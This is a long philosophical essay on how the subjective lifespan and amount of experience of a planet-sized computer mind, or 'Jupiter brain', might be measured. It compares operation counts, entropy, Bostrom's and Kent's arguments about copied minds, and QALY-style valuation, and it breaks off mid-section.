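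By the same formula, a Jupiter brain at 300 K would live exactly one subjective year per year of clock time, however much it processed. We shouldn't put much trust in this result, because the scaling law compares copies of the same creature, and a Jupiter brain is not a scaled copy of any creature. Transistors and neurons work at similar temperatures, yet transistors switch at least a million times faster. Dyson's subjective time uses temperature to measure speed, which works only where all the rates in a mind change together.

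Other physicists did not separate length from information. According to Sandberg, Frank Tipler measured subjective time by the growth of information when he considered life in a universe that finally collapses. In the model that Sandberg describes, the temperature rises as *t*^(−1/3), where *t* is the time left before the end, and the available power rises as *t*^(−2). The energy cost of a bit is proportional to the temperature, so the number of bits processed grows as ∫ *t*^(−2) *t*^(1/3) d*t*, which becomes infinite as *t* goes to zero. Sandberg doesn't apply Dyson's formula to this model, but if life stays as warm as its surroundings, the formula gives ∫ *t*^(−1/3) d*t*, which is finite. The last creatures therefore live for ever on Tipler's measure but for a limited time on Dyson's, with each subjective moment taking more processing than the one before.

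### Counting operations

Zero Powers (2001) suggested an informal version of the counting proposal in a mailing-list post, *Time*. An upload that has a thousand thoughts per second, where the original had a thousand per minute, would seem to live a minute in every second. This works for a copy of one person, but a Jupiter brain's thoughts have no human counterparts. If a thought involves the whole machine for ten seconds, it takes 10^50 operations, so counting it as one thought understates how much processing it involves. The obvious remedy is to use the operation as the unit.

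Yudkowsky suggests this in one sentence of *The Lifespan Dilemma*, an essay about how much risk a longer life is worth. He imagines a person with an 80% chance of living 10^(10,000,000,000) years, who can accept a very slightly lower chance in exchange for an incomparably longer life. He says that readers who find "years" ambiguous can measure the lifespan in computing operations instead, and that the choice of unit makes little difference at such numbers.

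He is right about his own case. At 10^15 operations a second, a human year contains about 3 × 10^22 operations, so changing the unit from years to operations raises the exponent from 10,000,000,000 to about 10,000,000,022. If we had underestimated the brain's processing by a factor of ten billion, the exponent would rise by another ten. Neither change could affect anyone's decision, because the offer raises the exponent to 10^(10,000,000,000). But for a Jupiter brain, we already know the number of clock years, so the answer depends entirely on the conversion factor.

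To calculate that factor, we divide the operations a mind performs by one brain-year, the number of operations that we estimate a human brain performs in a year. If *P*(*t*) is the mind's processing rate and *B* is a brain-year, the mind lives

*N* = (1/*B*) ∫ *P*(*t*) d*t*

subjective years. Brown's sphere performs 10^49 operations a second, against 10^15 for a person, so it gets through 10^34 brain-years in each year of clock time.

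Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived. If they averaged thirty years each, their lives total 3 × 10^12 years. The sphere does that many brain-years of processing in 10^−14 seconds, a hundredth of the time one of its parts takes to switch once. The total comes mostly from the number of parts working in parallel, which a measure of speed leaves out.

As a piece of bookkeeping, the definition is excellent. It gives a human being one year per year, it adds up over successive periods, and it yields a number for anything that computes. It also gives the right answer for an emulation sped up a thousand times, which performs a thousand times as many operations per second as it would at normal speed. The number for the Jupiter brain, however, depends on the estimate for the human brain:

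| Estimate for the human brain (operations per second) | Where it comes from | Brain-years per clock year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's range for matching the brain's abilities | 10^36 |
| 10^15 | The figure Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough | 10^34 |
| 10^17 | High end of the same range | 10^32 |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, least detailed emulation | 10^31 |
| 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom, more detailed emulation | 10^27 |
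| 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom, most detailed emulation | 10^24 |

Better neuroscience would narrow some of these estimates, but it wouldn't reduce them to one figure, because they describe different programs. Suppose somebody emulates a woman's brain at the finest of the three levels and runs it at normal speed for a year. If the emulation is conscious, she has one ordinary year of experience. But the emulation performs 10^25 operations a second, so with a brain-year based on 10^15, her year would count as ten billion subjective years. If we based the brain-year on 10^25 instead, a leaner emulation that gave her the same experiences with only 10^18 operations a second would count as living about three seconds in a calendar year.

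### One life, several totals

An engineer can change the number of operations without changing the woman's experience. For example, the computer might do each calculation three times and take the majority result to guard against errors, or recalculate a result that it could have looked up. Processing can also happen without consciousness, as it does in a person's brain during dreamless sleep. A Jupiter brain might use nearly all its capacity to predict the weather without being aware of the calculations.

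Counting only the operations in the most efficient program that produces a given mental life would remove the triple checking, but it assumes that such a program exists and that we could recognise it. Some mathematical problems have no fastest program, because any program for them can be improved. Efficiency also depends on the machine, since a computer with more memory can often do the same job in fewer steps. And the most efficient way to reproduce someone's behaviour might be to store her answers in advance and look them up, but a program that did this might have no experience to measure. To rule out such programs, we would already have to know which programs have which experiences.

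Stored bits are a poor alternative to counting operations, because a full memory holds as many bits after two years as after one, so successive periods wouldn't add up. If we counted only the growth in stored information, a mind with a full memory would have no further subjective years, even if it went on enjoying itself. The same would be true of a person who could no longer form lasting memories. Memory also needn't grow in proportion to subjective time. In Dyson's hibernating society, subjective time grows as *t*^(1/4), where *t* is clock time, but he thought that its archives could grow only as the logarithm of *t*.

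Counting the bits that a mind erases has the advantage of a physical basis, since erasing a bit must give off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. But Sandberg explains that a computer can avoid nearly all erasure by working reversibly, which means keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Any calculation can be done this way, though it needs somewhat more memory and time. The reversible version of a program therefore performs more operations but erases far fewer bits. Switching a mind to the reversible version would give it slightly more experience if the number of operations measures experience, but would take away nearly all of its experience if the number of erasures does.

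A Jupiter brain would have to do nearly all its computing reversibly, without erasing bits. If each of its 10^49 operations a second erased a bit at 300 K, it would give off 3 × 10^28 watts, about seventy times the output of the sun. A sphere 100,000 km across at that temperature can radiate only about 1.4 × 10^19 watts, which limits it to erasing 5 × 10^39 bits a second. At most one operation in two billion can therefore erase a bit, unless the machine has large external radiators or runs hotter. Dividing the maximum erasure rate by Dyson's figure for human entropy production gives at most 7 × 10^16 subjective years per clock year, about 10^17 times fewer than counting operations does.

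| What we count | Person, per second | Jupiter brain, per second | Subjective years per clock year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's moments, both at 300 K | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits of entropy, both at 300 K | 7 × 10^22 | at most 5 × 10^39 | at most 7 × 10^16 |
| Operations | 10^15 | 10^49 | 10^34 |

The human figure for entropy tracks experience even less closely than the figure for operations. Dyson's 200 watts include heat from the muscles and gut, so by this measure a person running has several times as much experience per minute as a person sitting and listening to music.

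### Is there a common unit of processing?

Even "operation" means different things in the two halves of the ratio. Brown counted computer instructions, and Carlsmith counted floating point operations, each of which combines two long numbers. If we counted each time a logic gate switches instead, one multiplication could come to thousands of events, and the Jupiter brain's total would rise accordingly. It is unclear how the human total would change, because a brain has no logic gates. A neuron fires, changes its connections and responds to chemicals, and nothing in its biology separates one operation from the next.

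If we convert one kind of processing into another by asking how much of the first it takes to imitate the second, the answer depends on which machine does the imitating. A computer needs perhaps 10^15 operations a second to do what a brain does. But a person imitating a computer, by multiplying two sixteen-digit numbers on paper, needs at least five minutes for a single operation. By that standard a brain counts as less than a hundredth of an operation a second, and the Jupiter brain lives more than 10^51 subjective years per year. Neither direction gives a neutral conversion rate, because each machine is bad at the other's work.

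### Does more information make time longer?

Perhaps we should measure subjective time by the information a mind processes rather than by its hardware. A slow-motion film shows us more detail per second and also makes events last longer, which suggests that an experience feels long when a lot of information passes through the mind. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea. In one experiment, people watch a series of identical images, each shown for the same length of time, until a different one interrupts the series. The odd image seems to last longer than the others. In 2004, Tse and colleagues suggested that the odd image attracts more attention, so people take in more of the cues the brain uses to judge duration.

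Geoffrey Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, an unpublished draft, argues that information density cannot be what makes an experience long. He points out that "information" could mean at least four things: the improbability of what someone perceives, which is the mathematician Claude Shannon's sense; the size of the mental representation, such as the number of yes-or-no answers needed to describe it fully; the fineness of detail in space or time; or the number of events that serve as cues to duration. These can vary independently. A woman who expects a crowded street and finds it empty receives a lot of information in Shannon's sense, but the scene can be described with few yes-or-no answers.

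On most of these measures, the amount of information can also change without any change in felt time. Hearing has a much finer time resolution than sight, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in what we hear than in what we see. Someone who takes off her glasses loses detail, and someone who closes her eyes loses most of the information reaching her consciousness, but neither finds that time speeds up. Lee adds that a mind with only thoughts, mental images and pains might still have subjective duration, although several of the measures apply only to perception. If a subjective year were a year's supply of perceptual information, a person who went blind would from then on live less than one subjective year each calendar year.

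Lee argues more generally that information might cause an experience to feel long without being what its felt length consists of. Sand running through an hourglass is similarly a measure of time and not time itself. For some purposes, the brain may have no special clock and may estimate duration from how much processing it has done, which could explain why an odd image in a series seems to last longer. But a flow of information isn't sufficient for an experience to feel long, because a creature with no mechanism for tracking time could take in a flood of information and feel no duration. Nor is it necessary, because a creature with an excellent clock that ignored information would still feel duration. Lee makes the same reply to Phillips's proposal that felt duration depends on the amount of conscious mental activity, which would also need a mechanism to register it.

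This is a strong objection to explaining felt duration by information, but it is weaker against a count meant only to measure the amount of experience. Lee allows that the flow of information is an interesting way to measure how much experience somebody has, and that people may reasonably want richer experiences for their own sake, but he denies that this amount is a length of time. A defender of the count can agree with him if she accepts that her unit is a year only in name.

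Lee doesn't offer another unit. He thinks that the stream of consciousness consists of short experiences, or "atoms", each of which presents a small stretch of time all at once. When we hear a tune, a single atom can present one note as earlier than another without itself containing an earlier and a later experience. How long something seems is a feature of single atoms, so a long series of them has no felt length except how long it seems when the person looks back on it. As evidence against a single inner time that stretches or shrinks as a whole, he cites a finding that when an odd sound seems prolonged, a light flickering at the same moment doesn't seem to flicker more slowly.

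Lee admits that this view has disturbing results. Five minutes and fifteen minutes of constant pain would not differ in how they feel, since every moment of one matches a moment of the other. They would differ in how long they seem afterwards, but few patients would mind a long pain less if a doctor promised to make it seem short in memory. Lee accepts these results because he thinks the evidence favours his account. Impressions of how long something lasted also give no obvious way to convert a Jupiter brain's experience into human years. Lee suggests that they may relate the length of an event to the rate of whatever processes a subject uses to track time, and a Jupiter brain has many processes, running at different rates, that could be used.

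### Counting only what is conscious

The best way to keep an information measure is to count only the information in conscious experience. This excludes triple checking and unconscious weather forecasts. The detailed and lean emulations of the woman's brain both get one subjective year, because their experiences are the same. It no longer matters how many logic gates make up a multiplication, or whether the computer is reversible.

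But this measure needs a theory that identifies which processing is conscious, in machines as well as in brains, and we couldn't check the theory against reports we already trust in a machine with no human counterpart. It also needs a way to count the bits in an experience. Lee asks whether there is an objective number of bits per second entering a person's consciousness, and each of his four measures has a problem here. Information in Shannon's sense depends on what the subject expected. A Jupiter brain that predicted its whole year correctly would receive no information from it, so by this measure it would have lived no time at all. The size of a representation depends on how the mind encodes it, so two minds could use very different numbers of bits for the same sunset.

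Even if we solved those problems and agreed on the number of bits in any momentary experience, we would still have to decide how to count an experience that continues unchanged. If only new information counts, an hour of constant pain counts for hardly more than a minute of it, much as a compressed film of a blank wall takes up little more space when it is longer. If prison sentences were measured this way, a prisoner in a bare cell would have to be held longer than one with books and visitors, because he would take in less new information each day.

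If unchanged content counts afresh at every moment, we avoid that result, but we need to know how many moments there are. Dyson assumed one per second for human beings, and the evidence on frames of perception suggests anything from 2 to 60. For a Jupiter brain, the number could depend on its fast parts or on its slow whole, a problem we also left unsolved when considering speed. If we knew the number of moments, we could multiply it by the information in each to get a version of Dyson's *Q* × *u* restricted to consciousness. But that total doesn't distinguish a longer life from a fuller one. By this measure, a Jupiter brain with a thousand times as much in its consciousness as a person, and the same number of moments per second, would finish a four-year sentence in about 35 hours, after only as many moments as a human prisoner has in that time.

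## Does a larger mind have more experience at each moment?

If we measure subjective years by counting operations, a mind that does twice as much processing lives twice as long, whether it runs twice as fast or is twice as large. But these changes are very different for the mind itself. An emulation that runs twice as fast gets through two days of meals and conversations in one calendar day, while one that is twice as large still gets through only one day of them, though she may notice more about each.

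An engineer could also make the woman's mind larger in several ways, such as by thickening every wire in her computer, starting an identical emulation next to her, or extending her mind so that she takes in more at once. The identical emulation is the easiest to think about, because we know what it would experience on its own.

### One experience or two?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the view that there are two "Duplication" and the view that there is one "Unification". He leaves aside how many people there are, since one person might have two experiences at once.

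Bostrom shows that the choice between Duplication and Unification affects how we should act. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Duplication implies that the copy would add another severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make it, while Unification implies that it would add none. Unification also implies that torturing someone would add no pain to the world if a brain in some distant galaxy were already in the state that the torture produces. Such a brain may well exist, because cosmologists' data suggest that the universe is infinite, and in an infinite universe random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody in such a universe could cause or prevent any pain.

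Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine our reason for trusting measurements. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers read 3.1 K because their instruments are faulty, but we can trust our own reading because accurate readings are far more common. On Unification, each possible experience occurs only once, however many observers have it, so accurate readings would be no more common than misleading ones.

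Bruno (2008), replying on a mailing list, called the ethical argument wishful thinking. He had a point, because a theory can have terrible consequences for ethics and still be true. But Unification is also hard to believe for reasons unrelated to ethics. Bostrom points out that if it were true, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that no other brain had been in, and stop two minutes later, when it entered one that had already occurred elsewhere. Whether you felt anything would depend on brains too far away to affect you. Bostrom found only one writer who explicitly defended Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff.

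### Splitting a computer down the middle

If two computers running the same conscious program have two experiences, we can ask when the second experience begins. Bostrom imagines turning one computer into two by slicing every wire lengthwise. He starts with an imaginary plane along the middle of each wire, and no current happens to cross it. He then slides a thin sheet of insulation along the plane and finally pulls the halves apart.

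Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because drawing an imaginary plane changes nothing and moving apart two halves that already work independently shouldn't matter either. Before the insulation, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed around it through the lower half. Afterwards, current can't cross between the halves, and they would do different computations if they received different inputs. The number of minds therefore depends on what the parts would do in other circumstances, as well as on what they do.

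This counts against measuring experience by the amount of hardware. Before the insulation goes in, the computer contains enough copper for two machines but has only one stream of experience. Bostrom adds that doubling each logic gate separately and joining the outputs before the next gate would not create a second stream, even though it doubles the number of operations, because a single gate does far too little to be conscious. If engineers instead ran an independent copy of a large section of the circuit for long enough, the copy would produce whatever experience it would have produced alone. The woman might then have two experiences of the smell of coffee and only one of everything else.

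Suppose that every gate in a computer gives the right output with a probability of only 99%. The chance that it gets through even a thousand steps without an error is about one in 23,000. Very rarely, though, it would go through exactly the same states as a reliable computer running a conscious mind. Would it be conscious too? It would be if the gates were completely reliable, but if their outputs were completely random, the machine would go through those states only by luck, and Bostrom thinks it would not be running the program at all.

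He finds it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability in between. It can't disappear piece by piece either, because every part of the computer is equally unreliable. So he suggests that the quantity of experience shrinks gradually while its character stays the same, and that a computer could have, say, 0.85 of a stream of experience. If a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, it still feels exactly the same, but there is less of it in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has it instead of two.

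One could reply that in such cases the computer has no definite number of experiences. Bostrom considers this reply and suggests that we could still adopt fractional counts as a more precise version of our ordinary concept. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, extend the doubt to the subjects who have experiences. They suggest that minds may come in whole numbers only because of how vertebrates happen to be built.

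### What carries over to a single mind?

Bostrom notes that the quantity of experience can vary even when its duration and character do not. This applies to large minds as well as to copies, so having more experience at each moment does not amount to having more time. If we run a copy of the woman alongside her for a year, there is twice as much experience, but neither of them has lived for two years.

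His method of counting is harder to apply to a single integrated mind. It works for copies because each half would have a known experience by itself. Half of an integrated mind might feel nothing by itself, or something unlike what it contributes to the whole. Bostrom's test also treats the connections that make a Jupiter brain one mind as a reason not to count its parts separately. So we can't conclude that a machine with the processing power of 10^34 brains has 10^34 times as much experience as a person.

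Bostrom's test may even imply that the Jupiter brain is not one mind. An emulation running at ten million times human speed would live through about 39 days while a signal crosses Brown's sphere, so nothing that happens on one side can affect the other until that much subjective time has passed. Messages sent earlier keep arriving, but for 39 days at a time each side responds to its own circumstances as if a sheet of insulation lay between them. If regions of the sphere can be conscious by themselves, Bostrom's reasoning suggests that distant ones have separate streams of experience.

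### Three ways to spend a million brain-years

Suppose we have a million brain-years of computing. We could run a million human-sized minds in parallel for one subjective year each, or one human-sized mind for a million subjective years. We could also build a single mind a million times as large and run it at a human pace for one year.

| Use of the computing | Brain-years used | Longest life | Years summed over all minds |
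|---|---|---|---|
| A million human-sized minds | 1,000,000 | 1 year | 1,000,000 |
| One human-sized mind, run for longer | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 years | 1,000,000 |
| One enormous mind at a human pace | 1,000,000 | 1 year, unless size adds length | 1, unless size adds length |

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2017) imagines that we scan the brain of Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old, and continue her life in a computer that has no effect on the outside world. We could run the same life *N* times at once on different computers, or *N* times in a row on one. Kent finds it hard to see any reason to prefer either. A long series is more likely to be interrupted by a catastrophe, but he assumes that every run finishes. He also asks how it could matter whether one life is just within or just beyond the reach of a light signal from the other.

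Even if we accept Kent's conclusion, a million minds at once are not equivalent to a million-year life, because his series doesn't make anyone's life longer. Each run starts from the same scan, with no memory of the one before, so the millionth Alice is still 21 when she starts. The million-year life in the table belongs to one person who carries her memories forward. A court that wanted someone to serve a thousand years could not get the same result by jailing a thousand copies for a year each. And if Hanson is right that uploads might go mad after a few thousand subjective years, a million copies that each run for one year would avoid that danger.

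Parfit, whom Kent quotes, imagined dividing into two people who would both remember his life. Together they would live twice as many years as he had left, and he allowed that "the doubling of the years to be lived" could be a reason to prefer division. He still concluded that division was only about as good as ordinary survival, and Kent is surprised that Parfit never explains why the extra years count for so little. One explanation is that the extra years don't give anyone a longer life, just as eight builders who do eight hours of work in an hour each live through only one hour.

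Kent suspects that identical lives are worth less than different ones. He finds it hard to believe that creating a billion identical Alices would be as good as creating a billion different people, and he would feel little extra gratitude if someone who had promised him another year of life also promised to run exact copies of it. He adds that one can consistently believe both that each copy has its own experience and that repeating the experience has no value. So even if Bostrom is right that copies add experience, we can't assume that they add value in proportion.

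Brown's sphere couldn't use all its processing power to run one human-sized mind. If its parts are a billion times as fast as neurons, a brain emulation could run at most about a billion times as fast as a brain, so using the whole sphere would take at least 10^25 emulations running in parallel.

### What could a larger mind have more of?

An enormous mind might have more contents in its consciousness at each moment. A person at a party can hear music, taste wine and feel a sore foot at once. A larger mind could watch a hundred cameras and hold forty conversations at once, and if it enjoyed each conversation as much as we enjoy one, it would plausibly have more pleasure at that moment. But more contents don't always mean more of what matters. Giving a person with a toothache a hundred new views of the street doesn't increase her pain.

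A larger mind might also have more *intense* experiences. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution limited our pleasures more than our pains. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal can improve those chances nearly as much, so animals needed very strong pains more than very strong pleasures. Designers could give a digital mind pleasures as strong as the worst human torments, or perhaps much stronger. But this argument is about how a mind is designed, and a small mind could have the same design.

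A pleasure might reach its maximum intensity once it takes up all of someone's attention. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a larger mind could still be "more conscious" and so contain a greater amount of an equally intense pleasure. Bostrom's account of fractional quantities of experience explains what this could mean, because it allows for more of an experience that feels exactly the same. But it doesn't give us a reason to think that extra processing in a single mind increases the amount of experience.

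A larger mind could also have other *kinds* of experience, such as emotions that no human has had or a sense of magnetic fields. These would make its life more varied, but it is hard to say how many minutes of sight would equal a minute of a magnetic sense.

Finally, the extra processing might be entirely unconscious. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of the human cortex processes fine visual detail, yet people who are blind or have blurred vision seem just as aware as anyone else. If we enlarged only those parts of a brain, it would perform more operations, but the person might be no more conscious than before.

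### Does welfare grow with size?

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. Changing the size of minds may be one way to create such beings, but they leave open whether the minds should be larger or smaller. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, huge numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and insects may already have a greater total capacity for welfare than humanity. If welfare grows faster than those resources, we should build a few giant minds. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size were exactly human size.

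Some of the other routes to large amounts of welfare in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* don't require any single mind to have much. For example, computers could copy digital minds so quickly that they soon outnumbered us. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the paper therefore seems to confuse two claims: that digital minds could collectively outweigh humans, and that one digital mind could do so individually. The first doesn't establish the second. An argument about a Jupiter brain requires the second claim, unless the brain is really a population of minds.

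We can't yet test in computers how welfare grows with size, but animals have brains of very different sizes. Some writers use the number of neurons as a rough guide to how much an animal's welfare counts. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so by this measure a benefit to one human counts as much as the same benefit to each of about 390 chickens. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested such a weighting as a very rough heuristic.

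Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for Rethink Priorities, finds the reasons for it weak. Neuron counts don't even measure processing very well, because neurons differ in how fast they fire and how many connections they have. Larger bodies also need more neurons just for basic movement and sensation. Shriver then examines four arguments that more neurons mean more moral weight:

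- Animals with more neurons may be more intelligent. But bees do surprisingly clever things with very few, and it is unclear that intelligence makes an animal's welfare count for more.
- A larger brain might contain more conscious subsystems, each with its own moral weight. This conflicts with the usual practice in consciousness science of relying on what people report, since nobody reports the experiences of such subsystems.
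- More neurons might make an animal more conscious, or make its pleasures and pains stronger. Yet a brain can gain neurons without any change in the processes that produce its feelings, and most leading theories of consciousness say nothing about the number of neurons.
- Some mental abilities require a minimum number of neurons. If the abilities are what matter, though, we can look for them directly.

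The argument from subsystems would also make a larger brain a group of subjects, so it wouldn't show that one subject has more experience.

Shriver would still include neuron counts in a score with other evidence. His report doesn't cover AI, but the case for counting operations in a Jupiter brain seems even weaker than the case for counting neurons in animals. Chickens and humans have brains that are made of similar cells and were shaped by evolution to avoid injury, while a computer the size of a planet might have neither feature.

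Rethink Priorities used a different method for its main comparisons between species. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, which defends these comparisons, explains that if only pleasure and pain matter, they estimate how intense an animal's feelings can be relative to a human's. The estimates suggest that many farmed animals can feel pain not much less intense than ours. A chicken might then suffer nearly as much as a person in the same minute, even though the person has 390 times as many neurons.

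### Welfare measured in human beings

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, used the welfare capacity of a typical human as a unit. They defined welfare capacity as an individual's capacity to gain benefits or suffer harms that matter morally in themselves. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, forecasters and researchers on AI and digital minds. Respondents estimated how many years after the creation of the first digital mind all such minds together would match the combined welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to count only minds with at least roughly human welfare capacity.

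The median estimates were one year to match a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Some respondents expected much slower growth, so the mean for a trillion was about 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never". Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

The respondents mostly did not expect this growth to come from enormous individuals. Their median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 7.5% of all digital welfare would belong to minds with more than a thousand times human capacity. The most common estimate was zero. Some doubted that such minds could exist so soon or that anyone would have a commercial reason to build them. Others thought that more processing might let a mind tell similar states apart more finely without making it feel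 proportionally better or worse. Some questioned whether "a thousand times human" meant anything. But some saw no clear upper limit to a digital mind's welfare and thought that humans might already have vastly more capacity than insects.

One respondent pointed out that the question about thresholds could refer either to the capacity at a given time or to the total accumulated up to then. Caviola and Saad had asked about capacity at a given time, so a trillion human equivalents would count the same whether they existed for a minute or a century. But their unit mixes size with speed. Some respondents thought a faster mind would have greater capacity because it fits more experiences into each second of clock time.

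### Length and richness

We can avoid this confusion by measuring speed and size separately, much as Dyson kept subjective time apart from complexity. Let *N* be the number of subjective years that a mind lives, and let its richness *R* be the amount of experience it has at a moment, scaled so that a typical person's richness is 1. The total amount of experience is ∫ *R* d*N*, or simply *R* × *N* if richness stays constant. After a calendar year, an emulation sped up a thousand times has *N* = 1,000 and *R* = 1. The woman with a hundred cameras has *N* = 1, and her *R* is greater than 1 if she is conscious of what they show.

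An operations count gives only the product of subjective duration and richness, and only if richness is proportional to the processing in each subjective year. If we measure a Jupiter brain's subjective time by how fast its parts switch, 10^34 brain-years of processing could be a billion subjective years with 10^25 brain-years of processing in each. If we measure it by the pace of its whole thoughts, the same total could be eleven subjective days, at a rate of 3 × 10^35 brain-years of processing per subjective year. We can't determine from the count which measure is right, or how much of the processing is conscious.

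Size belongs in *R*, because nothing that a larger mind might have more of makes its life longer. A court deciding when to release a prisoner would therefore look only at *N*, but for other purposes we may need both numbers. For example, if long lives drive uploads mad because there is too much to remember, a mind that takes in a hundred times as much each day might reach its limit after far fewer subjective years.

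Welfare raises harder questions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether clock time or subjective time sets the duration of a pain, and separately raises the question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. Someone who thinks only the total of pleasure and pain matters might say that a hundred pleasures at once are as good as a hundred in a row, and so care only about *R* × *N*. But many people would rather have ten good dinners on ten evenings than enjoy all ten at once, even with a mind large enough to taste every dish. Their preferences determine how much extra richness would make up for a shorter experience, which we can't work out from speed or processing alone.

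## Can it be defined by the value a person places on experience?

If people's preferences determine how much extra richness would make up for a shorter experience, perhaps we should measure experience by those preferences. We could ask a person how many ordinary human years they would accept in exchange for one hour as a Jupiter brain, and use the answer as the hour's subjective length. If they say fifty, the hour lasts fifty subjective years. The same hour would last about two minutes if measured by the pace of the mind's whole thoughts, 114,000 years by how fast its parts switch, and about 10^30 years by the number of operations it performs.

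A definition based on value avoids most of the problems with physical measures. The woman doesn't care whether the computer does each calculation three times, so the repetitions don't affect her answer. She can also weigh a hundred camera views against a longer evening with two eyes, a comparison that can't be made with a clock or a count of operations. Nobody seems to have worked out such a definition for digital minds in print, but health economists have used a similar one for decades and have learned a good deal about where it fails.

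### Two ways to turn value into years

Let *V*(*E*) be the value that an evaluator places on a stretch of experience *E*, and let *v*(*N*) be the value that she places on *N* ordinary human years. The evaluator is whoever's preferences set these values. On the equal-value definition, *E* lasts *N* subjective years if

*V*(*E*) = *v*(*N*).

On the value-unit definition, we take the value of one ordinary year as the unit and count how many units the experience contains:

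*N* = *V*(*E*) / *v*(1).

The two definitions can give different answers for an ordinary human life of *N* years, which has the value *v*(*N*). The equal-value definition gives *N* years, as it should. The value-unit definition gives *v*(*N*)/*v*(1), which equals *N* only if *v*(*N*) = *N* × *v*(1). So the definitions agree for lives of every length only if value is proportional to years lived. If it is, they also agree for any other experience *E*, because *V*(*E*) = *v*(*N*) then means *V*(*E*) = *N* × *v*(1).

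Suppose the woman thinks fifty ordinary years are worth only thirty times as much as one. Her hour as a Jupiter brain lasts fifty subjective years on the equal-value definition and thirty on the value-unit definition. On the value-unit definition, an ordinary human life of fifty years also lasts only thirty subjective years.

The equal-value definition needs her to judge only that the hour and the fifty years are equally good. The value-unit definition needs a scale with a meaningful zero, since otherwise "thirty times as much" means no more than "twice as hot" does in degrees Celsius. The obvious zero is no experience at all, and health economists use death this way. But Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues warn in *Immediate Death* that people in surveys may understand "immediate death" differently, and advise researchers to fix the scale by length of life instead.

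### Seven healthy years for ten unhealthy ones

Health services have to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. Economists do this with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poorer health usually falls in between.

The time trade-off is one way to find the number. An interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in some poorer state, with death at the end of either. If the person answers seven, the poorer state gets the value 7/10 = 0.7.

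The standard gamble uses a risk of death instead of a shorter life. *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement*, a review on chronic wounds, describes a choice between living with a condition for *T* years and accepting a treatment that gives *T* years of normal health with probability *p* and otherwise kills the patient at once. The interviewer varies *p* until the patient is indifferent. If that happens at *p* = 0.7, the condition again gets the value 0.7, because the gamble is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. But a cautious patient might insist on a 90% chance, and her answer would then reflect her dislike of risk as well as of the condition. Balázs and Brodszky (2026), in *Do we agree on health state outcomes*, found that time trade-offs and other methods give similar values on average, but that the gap varies a lot between studies.

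Both methods would work on our evaluator. Her answer of fifty years for an hour is a time trade-off. We could also offer her a choice between one certain year of ordinary life and a gamble that gives her either the hour as a Jupiter brain or nothing. If she is indifferent when the chance of winning is one in thirty, the hour is worth thirty times as much to her as the year, at least when she is gambling.

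Economists have argued over these two definitions under other names. In *Quality-adjusted Life Years, Utility Theory, and Healthy-years Equivalents*, Mehrez and Gafni (1989) objected that QALYs don't come directly from a person's utility function, the rule that represents her preferences in numbers. They proposed asking her how many years in full health she considers as good as a whole course of better and worse health. This "healthy-years equivalent" is the equal-value definition with healthy years in place of ordinary ones, while a total of QALYs works like the value-unit definition.

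Bleichrodt (1995), in *QALYs and HYEs*, worked out when quality-adjusted life years and healthy-years equivalents give the same number. If outcomes are certain, it is enough that what someone wants for some of her years doesn't depend on her health in the others, that her preferences about health stay the same throughout life, and that an improvement matters equally whenever it comes. Risky outcomes require a stricter condition. For example, one coin toss might decide which of two years is healthy and which is miserable, while another makes both years healthy or both miserable. Each year has an even chance of being healthy under either gamble, so the condition requires the person to be indifferent between them, but many people would prefer the first because it guarantees one good year.

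Enlarging a mind would make these conditions harder to meet. Someone who had enjoyed forty conversations at a time might find ordinary life dull afterwards. Her human years would then be worth less to her if they came after the enlargement than before it.

Critics complained that the healthy-years equivalent was just a more complicated time trade-off. Bleichrodt accepts that both start from the same answer, but they can differ when an economist takes the value 0.7 from a question about ten years and applies it to forty, which gives 28 QALYs. To find the healthy-years equivalent, the economist would have to ask about forty years, and the answer might be 20 or 35. We would be extrapolating in the same way if we concluded from the woman's answer of fifty years for an hour that a whole day as a Jupiter brain lasts 1,200 subjective years.

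### Do people trade years at a constant rate?

The shortcut assumes that the share of a life someone would give up for full health doesn't depend on how long the life is, an assumption called constant proportional trade-off. If ten years in a given state of health equal seven healthy ones, then twenty equal fourteen and a thousand equal seven hundred.

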